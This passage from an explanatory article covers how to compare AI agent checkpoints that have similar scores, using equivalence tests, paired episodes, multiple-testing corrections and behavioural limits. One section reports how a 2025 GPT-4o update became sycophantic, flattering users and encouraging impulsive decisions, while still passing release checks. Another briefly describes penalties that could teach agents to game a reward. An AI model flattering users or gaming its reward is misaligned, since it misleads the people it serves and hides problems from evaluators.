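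Some lucky passes may instead reflect a problem with the data. One bug in the Requests library accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes. According to the study's case descriptions, in one of those attempts the agent wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the library, and in another it made no edits at all. Either the tests pass on the unrepaired code, or the logs are missing an edit.

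Wasted effort is also a less reliable sign of a poor process than it seems. Agents looped back and forth in 48% of ideal passes but 18% of lucky ones, partly because ideal attempts tend to be longer and more thorough. Blind retries were about equally common in both groups, but they wasted 11.4 steps each time in lucky passes and 2.7 in ideal ones.

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) found a similarly misleading overall pattern in 9,374 attempts by 19 coding agents at the same 500 tasks. Longer attempts failed more often overall because hard tasks take longer, but among attempts at the same task, longer ones succeeded more often. Agents that gathered context before editing and spent more effort on checking succeeded more consistently, which supports examining how agents work as well as how long they take.

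### Do models with similar pass rates work alike?

Sahoo and colleagues also ranked the eight models by the average rating of their successful attempts:

| Model | Pass rate (%) | Average rating of passes | Lucky share of passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9 | 66.2 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8 | 67.4 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3 | 56.7 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6 | 56.1 | 19.4 |
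| GPT-4.1 | 59.9 | 54.7 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9 | 58.3 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 59.2 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 34.9 | 63.4 | 4.1 |

Every model's rank changes, and GPT-4o rises from eighth to third. The order is the same on the 22 bugs that all eight models solved at least once, so GPT-4o's position isn't simply the result of solving easier bugs. But the two models with the closest pass rates, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also have similar ratings and very few lucky passes. The table shows that pass rate and process are different things, but not that models with equal pass rates work differently. The evidence that equal scores can hide different behaviour comes from the individual attempts, which were all scored as passes.

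A study of 100 models tests the question about equal pass rates more directly. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, gave every model the same 10,388 recorded actions from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and calculated how probable each model found each action. Let $\ell_i(k)$ be the logarithm of the probability that model $i$ gives to action $k$, and $\bar\ell_i$ the model's average over all $M$ actions. The distance between two models is

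$$D_{ij}=\sqrt{\frac1M\sum_k\big[(\ell_i(k)-\bar\ell_i)-(\ell_j(k)-\bar\ell_j)\big]^2} .$$

Subtracting the averages removes a model's general confidence and keeps its preferences. Like System Neural Diversity, the measure compares policies in the same situations, but it doesn't require running the game again.

Fujikawa and colleagues then ran every model on 50 other ALFWorld tasks to test whether models that are close on this map act alike. The figures below show how much farther a model is, on average, from the remaining models than from its five nearest neighbours, in standard deviations. Higher values mean the neighbours behave more alike.

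| Aspect of behaviour in ALFWorld | Neighbours on the map | Neighbours in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of action types | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Whole sequence of actions | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Pairs of consecutive actions | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| First action | 0.61 | 0.41 |

Models with similar success rates act more alike than average. Similarly, in the task-allocation experiments, twofold differences in behaviour were less common when scores were closest. Neighbours on the map were even more alike, and much of this similarity remained after the researchers adjusted for success rate and model size (0.61 for whole sequences). The figure fell to 0.31 when they allowed only neighbours from other model families, so part of the similarity is specific to models in the same family.

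The result is clear only in ALFWorld, where the recorded actions came from. In three other environments the adjusted effect was weak, and on some measures it vanished or changed sign. Each model also attempted each task only once, so differences between models can't be compared with differences between repeated runs of the same model.

Some habits seem to persist across tasks. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analysed 27,803 attempts by 80 models and identified six stable traits after adjusting for the task and the harness. One is planfulness, which is higher in newer models and correlates with success. Because the analysis excluded intermediate checkpoints, these traits describe differences between finished models and don't show how a model changes during training.

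### Reaching a good position and finishing from it

A success rate can also combine two abilities that change separately. An agent has to reach a position from which it can finish the task, and then finish it. *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) separates the two by having one checkpoint start a task and another complete it.

Their ALFWorld experiment used two released checkpoints from one training pipeline, one trained to imitate demonstrations and the other trained by reinforcement learning (RL). Each had up to 48 actions to reach a position exactly two actions from success, which the researchers verified by trying every possible pair of actions. They then recreated that position twice and gave each checkpoint two actions to finish from it. If $A_W$ is the share of attempts in which checkpoint $W$ reaches such a position, and $C_{W,R}$ the share of those that checkpoint $R$ completes,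 the success rate is

$$J(W,R)=A_W\,C_{W,R} .$$

| Checkpoint that starts | Reaches the position (%) | Success if the imitation checkpoint finishes (%) | Success if the RL checkpoint finishes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 13.3 | 5.8 | 12.5 |
| RL | 82.5 | 48.3 | 79.2 |

The RL checkpoint was better at both parts. From the same 115 positions, it finished 95.7% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the imitation checkpoint. The finishing test is strict, though. In one task, which was to put a pencil on a shelf, the imitation checkpoint used its first action to look around and its second to walk to a shelf, so it failed one action short of finishing.

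The two checkpoints' success rates, 5.8% and 79.2%, are far from equal. But the formula shows how two checkpoints could behave differently and still score the same. A checkpoint that reaches a good position in 90% of attempts and finishes from half of those positions would succeed 45% of the time, as would one that reaches a good position in 50% of attempts and finishes from 90% of them. More practice at finishing would help the first far more than the second.

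Liu and Qian found a similar pattern when they combined checkpoints on a travel-planning benchmark. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the RL checkpoint completed 44 of 180 plans using information that the imitation checkpoint had collected. When the imitation checkpoint planned from information that the RL checkpoint had collected, it completed 40. The two combinations scored almost the same, although their strengths were in opposite halves of the task. However, these were combinations that the researchers assembled, not stages that one agent passed through.

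Comparing the checkpoints only on positions each reached itself would not separate the two abilities fairly. The imitation checkpoint reached a suitable position in only six of the 30 tasks, compared with 28 for the RL checkpoint, and those six tasks may have been unusually easy.

### An update that tested well

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 comes closer to a comparison of checkpoints, because it replaced one version of a model, then the main one in ChatGPT, with another. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

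In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI describes how the update passed its checks. Its standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. None of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers and released the update.

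Among other changes, OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This case shows that total scores can be favourable even when a model's behaviour has changed greatly in a way that none of them measures, but that its users notice. The scores were not flat in the strict sense, because OpenAI describes the results as good rather than equal and gives no figures to which a margin $\varepsilon$ could be applied. The change also went against what the company wanted, since it had never intended to reward flattery.

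OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing, and let some users opt in to a trial before release. It also decided that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality and reliability, could block a release even when the numerical results were good. Under that rule, OpenAI could have held the update back because of the expert testers' unease.

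## How should two checkpoints with equal scores be compared?

To compare two checkpoints fairly, investigators need to decide in advance how close the scores must be to count as equal and which behaviours matter. They can then run both checkpoints from the same starting conditions and test whether the scores are equal before looking for differences in behaviour. In practice, investigators commonly just keep the checkpoint that scores higher.

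### What researchers report and which checkpoint they keep

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning from 2016 to 2022. Half measured performance by win rate, 31% by return and 15% by reward. In 19 of the 29 environments, researchers had used only one type of measure, and 26 papers gave no indication of how much results varied. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) found little improvement in 29 papers from later in 2022. These counts are old, but in 2026 Cardei and colleagues still described the emphasis on aggregate scores as common.

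The choice of tests can create an apparent tie. On 14 StarCraft maps, the learning method QMIX clearly beat an older one called VDN. When Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the same data using only six of the maps, two from each level of difficulty, the difference disappeared.

Researchers usually keep the highest-scoring checkpoint of a run, and its score tends to be too high because it is partly due to luck. Under the standard settings that Gorsane and colleagues propose, a run of 2 million time steps has 200 evaluations. If all 200 checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 2.7 standard errors above the true one. Gorsane and colleagues therefore propose retesting the chosen checkpoint on 320 episodes, ten times the usual number.

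*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) reports that most papers on training language models with checkable rewards don't specify how they chose a checkpoint. In its own results, the choice made little difference where the score gaps were large, but several leads of less than a point reversed when the researchers switched between the best checkpoint overall, the best for each benchmark, and one from a fixed point in training.

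In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) train language models to understand implied meanings and save a checkpoint after every update. They test each checkpoint on the same set of up to 600 new questions and select the most accurate. If checkpoints tie exactly, they choose the later one, reasoning that it has had more training and is therefore "the more conservative choice to promote".

A fixed rule prevents hand-picking, but this one treats only exact ties as ties. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 600 questions is about 1.6 percentage points, while a single question is worth 0.17 points and can decide the winner. The reason for preferring the later checkpoint is also doubtful. If extra training left the score unchanged, it may still have changed the behaviour, so a team already using the earlier checkpoint might consider that one the safer choice. (Park and colleagues reduce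 this risk by penalising drift from the model they started with.)

The selection score is the training reward calculated on new questions, with the same language model judging the answers. It can show when a checkpoint has only memorised its training questions, but not when the judge is wrong. The judge agreed with people on 80 of the 100 answers the researchers checked.

### Setting up the comparison

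The margin should depend on the decision being made. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) compared two ways of training an image model. They scored how well the model separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. They used a margin of 0.01 because a smaller gain would not justify the more complicated method. They chose this margin only when analysing the data, and advise others to fix it beforehand. A warehouse owner might choose a margin of one parcel per episode if a smaller gain would not be worth replacing a working team.

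The behavioural measures need the same treatment. For the warehouse, they might include each agent's share of deliveries, the time agents spend blocking one another, and the number of parcels the team delivers with one agent switched off. Evaluators need to set the smallest difference that would matter for each measure. Cardei and colleagues recommend first identifying the moments when one agent's best choice depends on another's. They then count events per such moment, so that a busier team doesn't look worse merely because it had more chances to clash. They acknowledge that choosing the measures still takes judgement.

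Both checkpoints should then face the same episodes. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), for example, matching episodes had the same starting position, goal and obstacles. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some episodes being easier than others. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the size of the benefit. If $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are the two outcomes on one seed and $n$ is the number of seeds, then

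$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{paired}})=\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{independent}})-\frac{2}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_0),$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated difference. Pairing helps if the outcomes rise and fall together, does nothing if they are uncorrelated, and makes the estimate worse if they move in opposite directions.

Sharma simulated an economy of 100 households in which a government learned its tax policy with or without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth by 0.039. Pairing the runs by seed gave a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027 for the change. Treating the same runs as independent gave −0.097 to +0.018, which is too wide to establish the direction of the change. Output per person showed no clear difference under either analysis, so comparing output alone would have missed the fall in wealth inequality.

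Sharing seeds doesn't always help. In Knopov and Shvai's image experiment, the two methods' scores for individual images were no more alike when the runs shared a seed than when they didn't.

### Testing whether the scores are equal

An ordinary significance test checks for evidence against the assumption that there is no difference. Failing to find such evidence doesn't show that the scores are equal, because a small or noisy test may miss a large difference. An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the true difference $\Delta$ is at least as large as the margin $\varepsilon$, and requires evidence that it is smaller.

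Suppose an early and a late checkpoint of the warehouse team each play the same 100 episodes. The late one delivers 0.3 more parcels on average, the standard error of that difference is 0.4, and the margin is 1. The standard method, known as two one-sided tests, checks each end of the margin separately:

$$\frac{0.3-(-1)}{0.4}=3.25,\qquad \frac{1-0.3}{0.4}=1.75 .$$

Both values exceed 1.645, the cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so we can reject a difference of one parcel or more in either direction and treat the scores as equivalent within that margin.

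A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer and is easier to read. The interval is $0.3\pm1.645\times0.4$, or $-0.36$ to $0.96$, which lies inside the range from $-1$ to $1$. The level is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error rate.

Changing only the standard error shows how different the two kinds of test are:

| Standard error | Ordinary test at 5% | 90% interval | Equivalent within 1 parcel? |
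|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No significant difference | −6.28 to 6.88 | Inconclusive |
| 0.4 | No significant difference | −0.36 to 0.96 | Yes |
| 0.1 | Significant difference | 0.14 to 0.46 | Yes |

In the top row, the ordinary test finds no difference because the data are poor, and one checkpoint might be six parcels better. In the bottom row, the late checkpoint is better, but by too little to matter. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) applies the same logic to robot policies. It counts two policies as equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the margin, different if the whole interval lies outside it, and treats any other result as inconclusive.

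The test result in the warehouse example depends on pairing. Suppose each checkpoint's deliveries vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 5, and the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.68. The paired differences then have a standard deviation of 4, which gives the standard error of 0.4. With separate episodes for each checkpoint, the standard error would be 0.71 and the interval about $-0.9$ to $1.5$, so the test would be inconclusive.

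This test is stricter than checking that the difference between two observed averages is within the margin. Checkpoints A and B, with average totals of 24 and 25, could never pass it with a margin of 1, because the interval for their difference would be centred on the edge of the margin.

Investigators can also work out beforehand how many episodes they need. Adapted to paired episodes, Knopov and Shvai's formula for an 80% chance of confirming that two truly equal checkpoints are equivalent is

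$$n\approx\frac{s^2\,(1.645+1.282)^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. With $s=4$ and $\varepsilon=1$, this gives about 137 episodes. The 100 episodes in the example would have succeeded only about 61% of the time. Halving the margin quadruples the number, to about 550.

### When are more episodes enough?

Running more episodes is enough to compare two particular saved checkpoints, for example to decide which one to install in the warehouse. The policies are fixed, so the only uncertainty is how they perform across episodes.

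A claim about the effect of training needs several runs. Suppose a researcher wants to show that training beyond 10 million steps concentrates the deliveries among fewer agents. Each run gives one difference, between its early checkpoint and its late one. Five runs tested on 1,000 episodes each therefore give five observations of the effect of training, not 5,000.

Confidence intervals for comparing training methods are far too narrow when they ignore large variation between runs. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations of such comparisons, a nominal 95% interval that accounted only for the choice of test items contained the true difference about 53% of the time, however many runs they averaged.

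Their image experiment had too few runs to test equivalence reliably. With two runs per method, the scores differed by 0.0056, and the 90% interval for the difference ran from $-0.032$ to $0.043$, almost four times as wide as the equivalence range of $\pm 0.01$. The result was therefore inconclusive. Given the variation between runs, two runs per method would have confirmed equivalence only about 3% of the time even if the methods were identical. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 12 runs per method, or about 42 if the true difference were 0.0056.

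The figure of 12 is rough because it relies on a variance estimated from four runs. Knopov and Shvai suggest running a pilot of four to six runs per method to estimate the variance, then a fresh experiment sized using that estimate. In their test on a public collection of 1,000 trained networks, experiments planned for an 80% chance of success succeeded only 60% to 66% of the time, mainly because small pilots tend to underestimate the variance. Deliberately using a high estimate of the variance raised the success rate to between 78% and 80% but required more runs.

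The number of runs needed varies greatly between tasks. For one language task in a second collection, confirming equivalence within one percentage point of accuracy would take 636 runs per method, while for another about five would be enough. Gorsane and colleagues found that multi-agent studies typically used about five runs, and recommended ten, so many of these studies are unlikely to have enough runs for a tight margin.

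### Comparing the agents

Once the scores have passed the test, investigators can compare behaviour on the same paired episodes. They should also match interchangeable agents by role, so that two agents swapping roles isn't mistaken for two new behaviours.

Testing many agents on many measures will produce false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. The *Holm correction*, which Cardei and colleagues used to compare teams of different sizes, keeps that chance at or below 5%. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and applies the strictest threshold to the strongest.

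Suppose tests on the four warehouse agents' deliveries give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.03 and 0.20. The Holm thresholds are 0.05 divided by 4, 3, 2 and 1, or 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two results pass. The third would have passed on its own at 0.05, but it is above its Holm threshold of 0.025, so the procedure stops there. The data therefore support a change in only two agents.

A claim that requires every test to succeed needs no correction for multiple testing. *Learning from World Feedback* used three equivalence tests to support one conclusion, with p-values of 0.003, 0.018 and 0.042. Two of these would have failed a corrected threshold of 0.0167, but because the conclusion needed all three tests to pass, adding tests made a false success less likely. A correction would be needed if someone searched through twenty measures and reported the one that changed.

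### When two scoring rules pick different winners

Even a careful comparison can go wrong if the score is calculated differently at different stages. Zhang, Nie and Zhao call this *metric aggregation divergence*. In one test, they rebuilt the selection process of a published tool for designing epidemic policies. The tool searches for policies using average costs over simulations that include some random actions. It then re-evaluates the best candidates without random actions, rescales their costs, adds them with equal weights, and picks the candidate with the lowest sum.

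In 64.2% of 500 runs, the two rules selected different best policies (95% interval 59.9% to 68.3%), but the policies were very similar. Nearly all imposed close to the strongest available restrictions, and they differed mainly in the infection level that triggered them. When the choices differed, this threshold averaged 0.0201 under one rule and 0.0192 under the other, within a search range of 0.01 to 0.10. Within a run, the two thresholds differed by an average of 0.44 percentage points in either direction.

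Zhang and colleagues still call the shift material, but that depends on how fast the disease spreads. If the threshold is the share of people infected and infections double every week, a shift of that size near 2% moves the start of restrictions by about two days. That could matter in an epidemic, but "a different winner in 64% of runs" suggests a much larger disagreement. The percentage counts every change of winner, however slight, so it doesn't measure how much behaviour differs. In an ecological model from the same study, the winner changed in 83% of 300 runs, and the new winners were clearly worse, with lower average welfare and more inequality.

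The percentages may not apply to checkpoints from reinforcement learning, but the remedy does. Investigators should calculate the score with the same code during training, selection and final testing. In the epidemic example, this necessarily removed every disagreement. Running more episodes would not have helped, because the two rules measured different things. A shared rule can still be the wrong one, in which case the score will be wrong at every stage.

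### Four objections

If the reward includes everything the owner cares about, in every situation the team will face, either of two checkpoints with equal scores will do. But few designers can be sure that it does, and a high score does not establish it. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 39 training runs, each with nine checkpoints, for which both an imperfect score and the true accuracy were known. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest imperfect score lost an average of 0.129 in true accuracy compared with the best one available. Checking only 64 true outcomes per run, about seven per checkpoint, reduced the loss to between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on the method. With 1,024 checks, it was below 0.01. When two checkpoints have equivalent scores, choosing between them by their behaviour probably lowers the score by less than the equivalence margin.

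It sometimes makes sense to penalise undesirable behaviour in the reward. In Cardei and colleagues' experiment, a penalty for conflicts reduced them with hardly any effect on the task return, but only a separate count of conflicts could show that the penalty had worked. Cardei and colleagues argue that the reward sets what agents should achieve, while behavioural measures describe how they achieve it. Adding behavioural measures to the reward also creates new ways to earn it. For instance, a penalty for failed attempts to collect food could teach agents to stop trying. It is therefore sensible to keep some measures out of training, so that they can still be used to detect such shortcuts.

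Two checkpoints will almost never be identical, so comparing them on enough measures will almost always reveal some difference. Correcting for multiple tests only partly solves this, because many of the differences are real. Schaul and colleagues constructed a simple case, with no noise or approximation, in which an agent's preferred action keeps changing merely because the agent is working out the value of a policy. With enough episodes, a test will detect even a trivial change. Investigators should therefore ask whether a difference exceeds the smallest size that matters, and report it as established only if the whole confidence interval lies beyond that size. If they notice a difference they had not planned to test for, they can test it on fresh episodes.

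Choosing a checkpoint to use doesn't require a single number, although ranking on a public leaderboard may. Cardei and colleagues advise against replacing return with a single coordination score, because one measure can be misleading without the others. The warehouse team, for example, had clear aisles but did little work.

### Limits instead of a weighted sum

If investigators need a rule for choosing, they can set limits on the behaviours that matter and take the highest-scoring checkpoint that meets them. Unlike a weighted sum, this rule doesn't let a large gain in one quantity make up for an unacceptable loss in another.

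Suppose the warehouse owner wants a team that can cope with a breakdown, and measures how many parcels the team delivers with its busiest agent switched off. Assume that in checkpoints A and B the remaining agents deliver only as many parcels as they did before. In a third checkpoint, C, one agent delivers 20 of the team's 30 parcels.

| Checkpoint | Parcels | Parcels without the busiest agent | Weighted sum (second figure counts half) | At least 15 without the busiest agent? |
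|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 18 | 33 | Yes |
| B | 25 | 13 | 31.5 | No |
| C | 30 | 10 | 35 | No |

C has the highest weighted sum, even though it is the team that a breakdown would hurt most and the sum includes a reward for coping with breakdowns. With the limit, the owner would choose A. A much larger weight on that reward would also lead to A, but the owner would have to guess the weight, while people in the warehouse can discuss a requirement of "at least 15 parcels".

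Zhang and colleagues reanalysed a lake-pollution problem in which selecting a policy for reliability alone produced one that met limits on both economic benefit and reliability in 40.1% of 1,000 simulated futures. Selecting for how often a policy met both limits raised this to 55.2%, but the policy's reliability was 0.90 instead of 1.00. Some increase in the percentage was likely, because the second rule selected for the same quantity used to compare the policies.

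Limits also reject checkpoints that only just miss them. A team that delivers 14 parcels without its busiest agent fails, however good it is otherwise. Strict limits may also leave no checkpoint to choose. An owner whose robots never break down would be right to prefer C. As with the margin, the owner should set the limit before seeing which checkpoint it favours.
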